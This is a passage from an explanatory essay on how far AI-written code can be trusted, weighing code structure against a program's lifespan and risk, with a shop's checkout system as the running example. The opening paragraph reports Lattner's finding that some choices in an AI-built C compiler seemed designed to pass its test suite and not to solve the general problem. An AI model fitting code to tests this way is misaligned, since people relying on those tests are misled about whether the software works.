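Chris Lattner, a longtime compiler engineer, examined the compiler's code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner judged it a competent textbook design that a strong undergraduate team might produce, with parts that fit together sensibly. But several choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite. The compiler's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

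That is very close to Marcus's complaint, even though the project suited AI unusually well. Compilers have a familiar design, decades of published examples and clear tests of success, and GCC could provide correct results to check against. The shop has no existing program it can use to check when each discount code should expire.

### Software for a week and software for ten years

Good structure matters more in software that will change often. In a hypothetical example, each change an AI agent makes has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault in tidy code and a 3% chance in tangled code. A tool built for a single sales campaign might be changed ten times before it is discarded. It would accumulate an average of 0.1 hidden faults if the code is tidy and 0.3 if it is tangled, a difference that hardly justifies a day of restructuring. A checkout system changed 500 times over ten years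 would accumulate an average of 5 hidden faults if the code is tidy and 15 if it is tangled.

Ewerlöf uses risk instead of lifespan to decide whether someone has to read the code. Besides proofs of concept and personal software, Ewerlöf lists two cases in which nobody strictly has to: throwaway automation whose results people can check directly, and software that attackers build to cause harm. For everything else, the effort put into reading the code should depend on how many people a failure would affect, whether it would spread to other systems, and how soon somebody would notice. Most software that companies pay engineers to write, in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, tolerates little risk.

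The two tests can give different results. A script that moves the shop's payment records to a new database runs only once, so its structure hardly matters, but somebody should check it carefully because a mistake could be disastrous. A hobbyist's recipe program may run for years, but its owner can let an agent patch it indefinitely, since the worst outcome is a lost recipe. The checkout system needs both careful checking and good structure.

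There is also the least evidence about this kind of software. SlopCodeBench covers at most eight stages, SWE-CI stops after 20 rounds, and the compiler took two weeks. OpenAI's account covers five months, and the company writes that it doesn't yet know how well the architecture of a fully AI-written system will hold together over years.
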